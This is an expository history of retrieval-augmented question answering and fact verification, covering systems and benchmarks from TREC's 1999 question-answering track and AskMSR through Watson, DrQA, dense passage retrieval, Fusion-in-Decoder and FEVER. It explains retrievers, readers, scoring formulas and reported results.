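# Retrieval-Augmented Language Models: A History from Open-Domain Question Answering to Search Assistants

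## Retrieval-augmented language models and the systems before them

A retrieval-augmented language model looks up text in an outside collection when it receives a question and uses that text to answer. The most familiar example is a chat assistant that searches the web before it replies. The practice of searching before answering is older than these models. At the end of the 1990s, research groups were competing to build programs that took a question, searched a large collection of documents and returned a short answer.

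### What a model holds in its weights

A language model is a program that takes a text and estimates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The estimates depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Training runs the model on an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing and, after each prediction, adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

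Training a model to predict the next word stores facts in its weights. A model predicts the word after "Warsaw is the capital of" more accurately if its weights favour "Poland", and after training on enough sentences of that kind, they do. Nobody enters the fact, and no single weight contains it. Researchers call what a model learns this way its parametric knowledge, because weights are also called parameters. Closed-book answering means answering questions from this knowledge alone, with no documents supplied.

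A language model's training data ends at some date, and its weights contain nothing from text written later. For GPT-5, that date is September 2024. The cutoff is approximate because coverage varies by subject, so the data may include late developments in one field and omit much earlier ones in another. Retraining a large model costs so much that developers rarely do it just to update its facts.

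When a language model lacks a fact, it may make up a plausible answer, which is more troublesome than the missing fact alone. For example, a model might be asked "How many of Warsaw's inhabitants spoke Polish in 1933?" The figure may appear in its training text only once, or not at all. The likeliest continuation is still a number of plausible size, so the model produces a number, in a sentence as fluent as a correct answer. A plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources is called a hallucination.

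### Retriever, reader, index and external store

In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) used the Warsaw question to illustrate DrQA, a system that looks for its answers in Wikipedia. The example is useful for naming the parts of such a system.

The external store is the text collection that the system consults. It is separate from the model's weights, so an editor can correct a page without changing the model. DrQA used the English Wikipedia as of 21 December 2016, a little over five million articles.

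Running a careful reading program over five million articles for every question is impractical, so engineers prepare an index beforehand. The simplest kind lists the articles that contain each word, much like the index at the back of a book. Looking up "Warsaw", "Polish" and "1933" quickly rules out nearly the whole encyclopedia.

The retriever uses the index to pick out the few texts most relevant to the question. DrQA's retriever returned five articles. The reader takes those texts and finds or writes the answer. If the question is how many people in a city spoke Polish in 1933, an article about the city is likely to contain many similar numbers, such as its population in other years or how many people spoke other languages. The reader has to work out which number matches both the language and the year.

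Even a perfect reader can't find the answer if the retriever misses the right article, and a reader given the right article can still pick the wrong answer from it. Early readers copied a few words from the text, while later ones are language models that write their own replies. The later approach is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term that began in 2020 as the name of one trained model and now covers a family of methods.

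### TREC and the redundancy of the web

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions on any subject without being given the passage that contains the answer. Researchers got a common test for it in 1999, when the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), added a question-answering track. NIST's *Overview* of that year's track describes it as the first large-scale evaluation of its kind. The questions were short and factual, like "Who killed Abraham Lincoln?", and the most accurate systems found a correct response to more than two thirds of them. When responses could be 250 bytes long, about a paragraph, it was enough to compare the words of the question with the words of the text. When the limit was 50 bytes, systems needed more sophisticated processing. Systems in 1999 could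 already find the text around an answer fairly easily, but had more difficulty picking out the answer itself.

The usual measure was mean reciprocal rank. A system submitted five ranked answers to each question and scored 1 if the first correct answer was ranked first, 1/2 if it was ranked second, and so on down to 1/5, or 0 if all five were wrong. Its final score was the mean over all questions.

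Most entrants relied on parsers, dictionaries and similar linguistic tools, but Microsoft's AskMSR, which entered in 2001, relied on the size of the web. In *Data-Intensive Question Answering*, Brill, Lin and colleagues (2001) pointed out that search engines then indexed more than two billion pages, while the TREC collection held fewer than a million documents. Among that many pages, at least one probably gives the answer in almost the same words as the question. A program can match "Who killed Abraham Lincoln?" to "John Wilkes Booth killed Abraham Lincoln" without analyzing grammar. It has far more trouble with a text that calls Booth an infamous assassin and then refers to him only as "he" in a later sentence about the bullet that ended Lincoln's life.

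AskMSR worked in four steps. It first rewrote the question as weighted fragments of a likely answer. For example, "What is relative humidity?" produced, among other queries, the exact phrase "relative humidity is" with weight 5 and a search for the two words anywhere on the page with weight 1. To turn a question with "is" into a statement, the program simply tried the verb in every possible position. The nonsensical versions did little harm because hardly any page contained them.

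Next it sent the rewrites to Google and collected every run of one, two or three words from the page summaries. For each summary a run appeared in, its score went up by the weight of the rewrite that had retrieved that summary. A name that appeared in three summaries from a weight-5 rewrite and four from a weight-1 rewrite would score 19. About fifteen handwritten filters then raised or lowered the candidates according to the type of question. For "How many dogs pull a sled in the Iditarod?", a phrase with a number in it moved up and "dog racing" moved down. Finally, it joined overlapping fragments, combining "San" and "Francisco" into one answer.

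In *An Analysis of the AskMSR Question-Answering System*, Brill, Dumais and Banko tested the system on 500 questions from the 2000 TREC evaluation. Its five candidates included a correct answer for 61 percent of the questions, and its mean reciprocal rank of 0.507 would have placed it near the top of that year's short-answer entries. The mean reciprocal rank fell to 0.416 without the filters, 0.435 without the joining step, 0.450 with only the loosest form of search, and 0.266 with all three changes combined.

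How much repetition alone contributed is debatable. Dumais, Banko and colleagues (2002), in *Web Question Answering*, reported that accuracy rose greatly as the system analysed more matching passages. Lin (2007), who ran similar experiments on a system called Aranea, challenged the belief that such methods are "knowledge poor" and found that handwritten rules of thumb also contributed. The component analysis of AskMSR fits his view, since its most valuable single part was the filters, which encode what people know about questions. But a version with no linguistic knowledge still scored 0.338, a score that only one short-answer entry in 2000 had beaten. When *Web-based Question Answering* (2015) repeated the approach with newer search engines and a larger web, rewriting the questions was no longer necessary, and closer analysis of the questions and search results mattered instead.

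Repetition also helped systems choose between conflicting answers. One page might say that John thinks Andrew Jackson killed Lincoln, but the many pages that name Booth would outnumber it. This protects against stray errors but not popular ones, because the count measures how often people write something rather than whether it is true.

### Where the answer came from, and whether to give one

In 2001, TREC required each answer to come with a supporting document from TREC's own collection. AskMSR had found its answers on the web, so it searched the TREC collection for the question's words plus the answer and attached the best match. Brill and colleagues reported a score of 0.434 when the judges looked at the answer alone and 0.347 when the document also had to support it. The record of which source a statement came from is called its provenance. A document found after the answer is a weak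 form of provenance because the answer did not come from it.

AskMSR was marked wrong on some questions because its answers were more recent than the TREC documents. Asked who governed Alaska, it named Tony Knowles, the governor in 2001, while the TREC documents pointed to Steve Cowper, the governor in 1989. In tests on the TREC questions from 2000, about a third of the apparent errors were either cases like this or correct answers missing from the official key.

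The AskMSR team also studied when a system should decline to answer. A wrong answer is often worse than none, but TREC scored both as zero. Brill and colleagues first tried to predict failure from the wording of the question, but the method did not carry over to new questions. The score of the top answer was a better predictor, as was the kind of search that produced the evidence. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.238 when every summary came from the loosest search and 0.628 when at least a hundred came from exact-phrase searches. The amount of evidence a search finds can therefore help predict whether an answer will be wrong, and a model answering from its weights has no close equivalent.

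### Watson

IBM built Watson around the problem of deciding when to answer. Contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* lose money for wrong answers and have about three seconds to decide whether to try. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) aimed to answer about 70 percent of the questions and get more than 80 percent of those right. IBM's previous question-answering system had ranked among the top five at TREC, but it was right 13 percent of the time on *Jeopardy!* clues.

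The new architecture, DeepQA, ran on IBM's Watson computer. Watson had no access to the web during play. It drew on encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire, literary works, text that the team had gathered from the web in advance, and databases of structured facts. The databases gave trustworthy answers when a clue matched an entry, but Watson could simply look up the answer for fewer than 2 percent of clues. Plain text search covered far more clues but offered no good way to tell which of its answers were right.

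Watson therefore treated each possible answer as a hypothesis. Its searches produced several hundred candidates per clue, and quick tests cut these to about a hundred. It then put each remaining candidate back into the clue and searched again for relevant passages. More than 50 modules scored this evidence in different ways. For a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, Watson found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". Modules that counted shared words scored Ford and Nixon about equally. One that compared grammatical structure scored Nixon higher, since the clue describes the person who received the pardon. A final model, trained on old questions, combined all the scores into a single confidence, which Watson used to decide whether to buzz.

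A clue about the country with which Chile shares its longest land border shows how this design differs from AskMSR's. Simple search favoured Bolivia because the news had often reported a border dispute between the two countries. Watson's popularity module also favoured Bolivia, but its modules for geography, passage wording and source reliability outweighed it, so Watson gave the correct answer, Argentina.

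By 2010 Watson was getting about 85 percent right on the 70 percent of clues that it chose to answer. Past human winners had typically answered between 40 and 50 percent of a game's clues and got 85 to 95 percent of them right, though they also had to beat two rivals to the buzzer. These figures are better evidence of the system's ability than the televised match, since Ferrucci and colleagues warned that a few games prove little statistically. Still, the match made headlines. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalled watching Watson soundly defeat two human champions on 14 January 2011, after almost four years' work. The project had a core team of about 20, had run more than 5,500 experiments by 2010, and used some 2,500 processor cores to cut the time per question from two hours to a few seconds.

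### When the answer appears only once

AskMSR depended on finding the same answer in many places, and Watson also benefited a good deal from this repetition, despite its scoring modules. A system that searches a single encyclopedia lacks this advantage. Brill and his co-authors had already noted that a small source is likely to contain only one answer to any question, in whatever words its writer chose. Only 37 of the 2001 TREC questions had 25 or more documents with a correct answer.

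They gave the example of a question about which birthstone belongs to June, which only one document in the collection could answer. It described a London jewellery shop holding a festival of pearls during June, and added that the pearl is the "birth-stone" of people born "in that month". A program had to connect "that month" with June and recognise the hyphenated spelling, and only three of the competing groups found the document. On the web, AskMSR could avoid both difficulties because other pages stated the fact in plainer words.

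Chen and colleagues deliberately chose the harder setting, with Wikipedia as the only source, to push research towards reading. The evidence for the Warsaw figure might occur in a single sentence, and a system that cannot compare answers across many sources must read that sentence correctly. They also wanted a method that anyone could apply to other documents, such as books or a daily newspaper, so they made no use of Wikipedia's links or categories.

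Since then, four hopes have drawn researchers to language models that consult an external store:

- Knowledge that people can update. If the facts are in the store, a new page about the governor of Alaska should be enough to change the answer, with no retraining.
- Smaller models. Weights that need not hold every fact could be fewer, and the model cheaper to train and run.
- Answers that people can trace to their sources. A system that reads a page before it answers can name the page, and a person can go and check it.
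- Truer answers. A model with the right sentence in front of it should have less occasion to invent a number. This is the most demanding of the four, since a claim can be supported, meaning that it follows from the source cited for it, and still be false because the source is wrong.

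## Retrieving passages and reading them for an answer

To answer the question about Warsaw, a program has to find the right article and then pick the right number out of it. Reading comprehension tests cover only the second step, because each question comes with a short passage that contains the answer. In retrieve-then-read question answering, the program gets only the question and a large collection of text, so it has to do both steps. Chen and colleagues tested the same reader under both conditions, which let them measure how much harder the full task is.

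### How DrQA retrieved and read

DrQA's retriever used no machine learning. It ranked articles by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives a word a high weight in an article if it appears often there and in few other articles. In its simplest form,

weight = tf × log(N / df)

where tf is the number of times the word appears in the article, N is the number of articles in the collection and df is the number that contain the word. If 20,000 of five million articles mention "Warsaw", a single mention has a weight of log 250, or about 5.5. Nearly every article contains "in", so its weight is close to zero. An article's score adds up the weights of the words that it shares with the question.

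This score ignores word order, so DrQA also counted pairs of adjacent words. Storing every different pair in Wikipedia separately would take too much memory, so DrQA used a hash function to assign each pair to one of about 16.8 million numbered slots. Unrelated pairs sometimes share a slot, but the number of slots doesn't grow with the number of pairs. Counting pairs raised the share of film questions with an answer in the top five articles from 54.4 to 70.3 percent. On three other question sets, it changed the share by less than two percentage points.

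DrQA's reader was a recurrent neural network, which processes text token by token and carries information forward. It ran through each paragraph in both directions, so its representation of a token reflected the words on either side. Its input for each token also included whether the same word appeared in the question and how similar the token was to the question's words, so that "car" could match "vehicle". Two classifiers then estimated the probability that the answer started at each token and the probability that it ended there. DrQA returned the short stretch of text with the highest product of start and end probabilities.

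Removing either signal lowered the reader's score for word overlap with the correct answer from 78.8 to 77.3. Removing both lowered it to 59.4, so either signal could largely make up for the loss of the other.

### From one paragraph to all of Wikipedia

Chen and colleagues trained the reader on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Annotators wrote its questions about Wikipedia paragraphs so that a stretch of the paragraph would answer each one. The usual measure is exact match, the percentage of questions for which the program's answer matches a reference answer, ignoring small differences such as capitalization.

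DrQA's reader scored 69.5 percent when given the right paragraph and 49.4 percent when given only the right article. DrQA scored 27.1 percent when it had to search all of Wikipedia.

The retriever caused only part of this drop. Its five articles contained the answer to 77.8 percent of the questions. If the reader had done as well on those questions as it did with the paragraph supplied, DrQA would have scored about 54, twice its actual result. Retrieval also played no part in the 20 points lost between paragraph and article. Chen and colleagues attributed many of the wrong answers to sentences closely related to the topic. The reader had trained on one paragraph at a time, so it had not learned to compare paragraphs, which was now most of its task.

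The 77.8 percent figure also overstates the retriever's performance, because it counts any appearance of the answer's text. If the answer is "32", an article may contain that number for an unrelated reason.

Extra training on paragraphs that a program had matched to questions raised DrQA's score on SQuAD to only 29.8. On questions from TREC, the same version lost some accuracy by searching only one encyclopedia. It scored 25.4, against 31.3 for YodaQA, an open-source system modelled on IBM's DeepQA that also drew on websites and databases.

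### Questions from people who did not know the answer

Part of the difficulty came from SQuAD itself, because some of its questions are clear only alongside the paragraph they were written about. One names a motoring club in Southern California and asks "what other AAA Auto Club chose to simplify the divide?" Without the paragraph, even a person with a good search engine would have to guess what "the divide" was.

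Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, described two further problems with using SQuAD for open-domain question answering and urged researchers to stop. Annotators who have just read a paragraph tend to reuse its words in their questions, which makes searching by shared words look better than it would on ordinary questions. SQuAD's roughly 100,000 questions also come from only 536 articles, so a retriever trained on them learns from a tiny part of Wikipedia.

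Two other datasets largely replaced it. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, such as "What does the zip in zip code stand for?", for which annotators found answers in Wikipedia articles. The open-domain version discards the articles and keeps only questions with answers of at most five tokens. TriviaQA collects questions from trivia and quiz-league websites, whose writers knew the answers but didn't base the questions on a particular paragraph.

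Trivia writers put hints in their questions that a person looking for information would not know. The annotators of Natural Questions relied on a search tool to find the answers, so the dataset favours answers that the tool finds easily. Natural Questions is still closer than trivia to what people ask a search engine. Whether the question's writer knew the answer turned out to matter a great deal for retrieval.

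### Learning to retrieve without knowing the right passage

TF-IDF and its close relative BM25 are forms of sparse retrieval, which compares the words of a question with the words of a text. BM25 refines TF-IDF in two ways. Repeating a word adds less and less to the score, and long texts get less credit for containing it. For each word that the question and text share, BM25 adds

log-weight × tf × (k + 1) / (tf + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

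where the log-weight is higher for rarer words, and k and b are settings. With k at 0.9 and a text of average length, a word that appears ten times counts only 1.74 times as much as a word that appears once. BM25 is fast and needs no training, but it can't connect "bad guy" with "villain".

Dense retrieval compares learned vectors instead. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and training adjusts the encoder until the vectors for questions are close to the vectors for the passages that answer them. Identifying those passages is difficult because most datasets supply an answer but no passage.

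The system that Lee and colleagues built, ORQA (Open-Retrieval Question Answering), treats the right passage as a latent variable, something that training has to infer without observing it. The score of a possible answer is the sum of a retriever score for the passage and a reader score for the stretch of text within it. For each training question, ORQA retrieves its five best passages from about 13 million, finds every stretch of text that matches the known answer, and adjusts itself to reduce

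loss = −log (total probability of all matching stretches)

No one has to label which matching passage is the real evidence, but some passages match by accident. If the question is how many districts Alabama has, ORQA might retrieve a passage that says the state is one of seven that tax food at the full rate. The passage contains the right number but is unrelated to the question. A randomly initialized retriever would also seldom find a match at all.

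Lee and colleagues therefore first trained the retriever on the inverse cloze task, which needs no questions. They took a random sentence from Wikipedia and had the retriever pick out its surrounding text from among passages that had surrounded other sentences. For example, to match a sentence saying that "they" are slower than horses but have great stamina with a passage on zebras, the retriever needs more than shared words. They removed the sentence from its passage in 90 percent of cases and left it in for the rest, so that the retriever also learned to match words. The score on final answers was almost 10 points lower when they always removed the sentence, and 6 points lower when they never did.

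ORQA did better than BM25 with the same kind of reader on questions from people looking for an answer, but worse on questions from people who already knew it. On Natural Questions, ORQA scored 33.3 percent exact match against 26.5 for BM25, and it led by 9 and 19 points on two other sets of real queries. It was slightly behind on TriviaQA, 45.0 to 47.1, and far behind on SQuAD, 20.2 to 33.2. A person who already knows the answer tends to use the words that appear near it, which is where BM25 is strongest. ORQA also had trouble with precise names. Asked when *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down* came out, it gave the date of an earlier book in the series.

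### Dense passage retrieval

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, showed that the preliminary exercise was unnecessary. Their retriever, DPR, uses two copies of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a great deal of text. One copy encodes questions and the other encodes passages, each as a vector of 768 numbers. The score is the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

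score(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here E_Q is the question encoder and E_P is the passage encoder. Because neither encoder needs the other's input, DPR can encode all 21 million 100-word passages in advance. When a question arrives, DPR encodes only the question and searches for the nearest passage vectors.

Training uses a contrastive loss, which compares one right passage with several wrong ones, called negatives:

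loss = −log [ e^s⁺ / (e^s⁺ + sum of e^s⁻ over the negatives) ]

where s⁺ is the score of the right passage and each s⁻ the score of a negative. The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the right passage, and the loss falls to zero as that share approaches 1.

As a made-up example, suppose the vector for "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" is (2, 1). A passage on the villain Sauron has the vector (1, 2), so its score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. A passage about zebras, with the vector (−1, 1), scores −1. If the zebra passage is the only negative, the Sauron passage has 99.3 percent of the total and the loss is 0.007, so training has almost nothing left to correct. Suppose we add a second negative, a passage on the making of the films with the vector (2, −1), which shares many words with the question but doesn't answer it. It scores 3, so the Sauron passage's share drops to 73 percent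 and the loss rises to 0.32. To reduce the loss, training has to separate the Sauron passage from the one about the films, and the retriever needs to be able to tell passages that answer a question from those that only share its words.

Passages like the one about the films are hard negatives. DPR gets them by taking passages that BM25 ranks highly but that don't contain the answer. It gets easier negatives with little extra computation by reusing the right passages for other questions in the same training batch. With only these easier negatives and a batch of 128 questions, DPR's top five passages included the answer for 55.8 percent of the development questions from Natural Questions. Adding one BM25 negative per question raised this to 65.8 percent, while adding two gave no further gain in smaller batches.

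On the Natural Questions test set, DPR's top 20 passages contained an answer for 78.4 percent of questions, against 59.1 percent for BM25. On the TriviaQA test set, the figures were 79.4 and 66.9 percent. A thousand training examples were enough for DPR to beat BM25 on Natural Questions. DPR also led to better final answers on that dataset. With the same type of reader, exact match was 41.5 percent with DPR and 32.6 percent with BM25, while ORQA had reached 33.3 percent. On SQuAD, BM25 had the higher exact match, at 38.1 percent against 29.8 percent for DPR.

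BM25 and DPR make different mistakes. For a question about the body of water between England and Ireland, BM25 returned a passage on British Cycling that repeats both country names, while DPR found the Irish Sea. For "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?", BM25 found the actor, while DPR returned a passage on a Norwegian actor who had played Thor Heyerdahl. Unusual names work very well as search terms for BM25 because it matches words, but DPR's 768-number vectors may not preserve them.

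Dense retrieval also made the index slower to build. Encoding Wikipedia took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and arranging the vectors for fast search took another 8.5 hours on one server. Building a word index took about half an hour.

### Reading a hundred passages together

DPR's reader still chose one passage and copied the answer from it. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, replaced it with a model that combines evidence from many passages and writes the answer itself. Their method, Fusion-in-Decoder, starts from T5, a Google language model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The encoder processes each passage separately, together with the question. The decoder then draws on all the encoded passages at once:

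answer = D([E(p₁); E(p₂); …; E(pₙ)])

where E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and each p is a passage joined to the question. Separate encoding keeps the cost down. The encoder compares every token with every other token in its input, so 100 passages of 250 tokens in one long text would need 625 million comparisons. Handled separately, they need 6.25 million.

The larger Fusion-in-Decoder model, with 770 million weights, scored 51.4 percent on Natural Questions and 67.6 on TriviaQA. The best results for DPR with its copying reader were 41.5 and 57.9. Reading 100 passages instead of 10 added 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA, while most copying readers did best with 10 to 20. AskMSR had also gained by pooling evidence from many texts, though it only counted repeated phrases. The retriever still mattered, since a Fusion-in-Decoder model of the same size that used BM25 scored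 44.1 on Natural Questions.

A reader that copies its answer from a passage can be wrong, but a person can always check the answer against that passage. A generated answer might not appear in any retrieved passage, as the survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) notes. Fusion-in-Decoder also doesn't identify one passage as its source, so its answers were more accurate but harder to trace. *FiE* (Kedia, Zaidi and Lee, 2022) reported that answers from generative readers often contained hallucinations. Its model had no decoder and shared information between passages in the encoder. It beat the previous best result on Natural Questions by 2.5 points with a quarter of the weights, which suggests that Fusion-in-Decoder's gain in accuracy came largely from combining passages rather than from generating text freely.

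### Testing dense retrieval against BM25

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, ran the released DPR models in their own software and got almost the same results. Their BM25, however, did better than the original on every dataset, by nearly seven points on average, so the original comparison had understated BM25. They couldn't find out why their BM25 did better, because Karpukhin and colleagues had not released the code for theirs. The table gives the percentage of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages. The DPR model shown was trained on all the datasets except SQuAD.

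| Dataset | BM25, original | BM25, replication | DPR, replication | Both combined, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 79.5 | 82.6 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 62.4 | 75.0 | 77.1 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 80.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | 52.0 | 75.1 |

In Ma and colleagues' tests, DPR kept a clear lead over BM25 on Natural Questions, but its lead on TriviaQA shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Final answers on TriviaQA were slightly better with BM25, at 58.8 percent against 57.5 with DPR. The largest change was in hybrid retrieval, which adds the two methods' scores together. Karpukhin and colleagues had found little benefit in it, but Ma and colleagues found that it beat either method alone on every dataset. The two methods seldom return the same passages. On Natural Questions, only 6 percent of the passages in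 either method's top 20 appeared in both lists.

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, found a much larger weakness in DPR on questions that look easy. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 24 kinds of questions, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" DPR's top 20 passages contained the answer for 49.7 percent of the questions, compared with 72.0 percent for BM25. For questions about birthplaces, the figures were 25.4 and 75.3 percent.

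DPR did well when the question named a famous person and much worse as the names became rarer, while BM25's accuracy depended far less on fame. Rare names only partly explained DPR's errors, since it reached 73.9 percent on birthplace questions after training on birthplace questions about other people. Nearly all of the improvement came from retraining the passage encoder. Before retraining, passages about birthplaces were close together in the vector space, which made it hard to tell one person's passage from another's.

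But the retrained model dropped from 80.1 to 62.8 percent on Natural Questions, and it still trailed BM25 across the 24 kinds of question. In *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*, Shavarani and Sarkar (2024) later chose documents by the entities named in the question, which they found more accurate and more efficient for questions of this kind.

Most retrievers have to work on collections for which nobody has written training questions. In *BEIR*, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) tested ten methods this way on 18 datasets, which included scientific papers, financial questions, tweets and arguments. No method was best on every dataset. BM25 performed well, and dense retrievers often did worse. On average, the best results came from rerankers and late-interaction models, which need more computing resources. Rerankers read each passage found by a first search alongside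 the question, while late-interaction models keep a separate vector for every token instead of one per passage.

BEIR itself was biased towards BM25. For much of its data, people had judged documents found by word-matching searches, and a method was marked wrong for retrieving a relevant document that nobody had judged. When Thakur and colleagues added the missing judgments for TREC-COVID, a collection of research on the pandemic, the other methods' scores improved significantly.

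Dense models have since become much stronger. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) compares BM25 with recent models on seven BEIR datasets, using a score that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant documents near the top of the list. On TREC-COVID, Qwen3-Embedding (2025) scored 0.892 and BM25 scored 0.656. A common Python version of BM25 scored only 0.459 on the same collection, so the choice of BM25 implementation can make a comparison misleading. BM25 also does badly on some natural questions. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), it placed a correct passage first for only 22.7 percent of the questions in QASPER, which people wrote about research papers. Tang, Li and colleagues, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), still describe BM25 as a strong baseline that needs little computation but is weak on paraphrase.

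Some limits on dense retrieval come from the size of the vectors, and better training cannot remove them. Suppose that each vector were a single number and three passages had the values 1, 2 and 3. A question with a positive number would always rank passage 3 first, and one with a negative number would always rank passage 1 first. No question could rank passage 2 first or return passages 1 and 3 as the top two. With two numbers per vector, the passages could sit at the corners of a triangle, and any two of them could be the top two for some question.

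Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that, however long a retriever's vectors are, their length limits how many different sets of top results it can return. They built a dataset of very simple questions, called LIMIT, to test this, and even the best embedding models failed on it. BM25 can return far more of these sets because it in effect gives every word its own dimension. Late-interaction models also avoid the limit of one vector per passage, but they have to store many more vectors.

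## Checking a claim against evidence

A program that can search for an answer can also check a claim. In evidence-based verification, the program searches a collection for relevant sentences and labels the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". It returns the sentences with the label so that a person can see the basis for the verdict.

A claim can be harder to search with than a question, because the claim may not contain the words needed to find the evidence. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." The sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes it, but a program that searches for facts about Fiji's islands may not find that sentence.

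The verdict is also narrower than a judgment of truth. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because Wikipedia, their collection, is only one possible source. The right label can change when the collection changes. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was correct until July 2019. A program that checks it against her Wikipedia page should change its verdict once an editor adds her win. Pages in the collection can also contradict each other. Different Wikipedia pages ranked Pakistan's economy as the 41st and the 42nd largest, so a program could find evidence for and against either figure.

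### How FEVER's claims came about

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) contains 185,445 claims, all written by annotators. Each annotator received a sentence from the introduction to one of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and turned it into short claims, each with one fact about the page's subject. Annotators also received the opening lines of the pages the sentence linked to, so they could add a second fact without relying on memory.

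The annotators then altered these claims in six ways. They could paraphrase a claim, negate it, make it more general, make it more specific, or replace something in it with a similar or a dissimilar thing. Some changes left the claim supported, while others made it false or impossible to check. Most annotators negated claims by just adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to highlight the word and discourage this.

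In a separate step, annotators who had not seen the source sentence labelled each claim and picked out the sentences that justified the label. Under the guidelines, they could not use their own knowledge. The sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" doesn't refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships, so the right label is "not enough information". About 17 percent of claims needed more than one sentence of evidence. For example, to support the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a program needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank.

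### No credit without the evidence

Thorne and colleagues did not want to reward lucky guesses, so they counted a verdict only if the evidence was right too. This measure became known as the FEVER score. For each claim,

score = 1 if the label is right and either the label is "not enough information" or the returned sentences include one complete set of evidence; otherwise 0

Their baseline used DrQA's retriever to fetch five articles, then a second TF-IDF search to keep the five sentences most similar to the claim. An inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another or contradicts it, then chose the label. On the test set, the baseline chose the right label for 50.9 percent of claims but scored only 31.9 percent under the evidence rule. The three labels were equally common in the test set, so always answering "not enough information" would have scored 33.3 percent under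 the same rule.

Most of the errors came from the search. The five retrieved articles contained complete evidence for 55.3 percent of the development claims that could be decided from Wikipedia, and the five selected sentences for only 44.2 percent. When Thorne and colleagues supplied the correct sentences, the inference model labelled 80.8 percent of claims correctly.

Claims labeled "not enough information" came with no sentences for training the inference model. Thorne and colleagues tried filling the gap with random Wikipedia sentences and with sentences from the article closest to the claim. The model trained on random sentences did better when it was given the correct evidence, scoring 88.0 percent. In the full pipeline, however, it scored 23.5 percent, against 32.6 percent for the model trained on sentences from the closest article. A model that has seen only unrelated text under "not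 enough information" treats any related sentence as grounds to support or refute the claim, and a retriever returns related sentences nearly every time. DPR's training later benefited from hard negatives for a similar reason.

In 2018 the FEVER team opened the task to competitors. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reported that 19 of 23 teams beat the baseline, which scored 27.5 percent on the new test set. Eight teams scored below the 33.3 percent that a system would get by always answering "not enough information". The winner, UNC-NLP, labeled 68.2 percent of claims correctly and scored 64.2 percent, so it had largely closed the gap between choosing the right label and also finding the required evidence.

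Most teams kept the three stages and improved the search. Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis (2020) found in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* that several FEVER systems reused DrQA's retriever. UNC-NLP instead matched keywords in the claim to page titles and used page views to help rank the pages. Returning many sentences also helped, since the score did not penalise irrelevant ones. A team called Papelo returned sentences that were correct 92 percent of the time, but they covered only half the claims that needed evidence. Athene, a team from Darmstadt, covered 85 percent of those claims and finished one place higher, although only 24 percent of its sentences were correct.

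The evidence rule depends on the list of accepted evidence, and FEVER's list had gaps. Annotators had found about 72 percent of the sentences that more careful annotators found without a time limit. After the competition, volunteers examined the evidence that teams had submitted for 618 claims. They added 308 sets of evidence and found 87 claims labeled "not enough information" that could be supported or refuted using Wikipedia.

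### Verdicts from the claim alone

Schuster and colleagues trained BERT to label FEVER claims without evidence. It was right 61.7 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent for chance, and did better than any of the original baselines did with evidence. The strongest system that used evidence was only about 8 percentage points more accurate.

To find out how, they looked for phrases that went with a particular label, using a measure called local mutual information:

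LMI(phrase, label) = p(phrase, label) × log( p(label | phrase) / p(label) )

The logarithm is large when a phrase makes a label much more likely than usual. The first factor lowers the score of phrases that are too rare to matter. The phrases with the highest values for "refuted" were nearly all negations, such as "did not", "yet to", "refused to" and "failed to". In the training data, 83 percent of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, although only about a fifth of the claims were refuted. The annotators had found less obvious ways than "not" to negate a claim, but they kept reusing the same few.

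BERT might also have known some of the facts from its earlier training on Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a simpler model on the claims, first with word vectors that carried some knowledge from other text and then with random ones. It reached 57.3 percent with the first set and 54.1 percent with the random one, so most of its advantage over chance came from the claims' wording.

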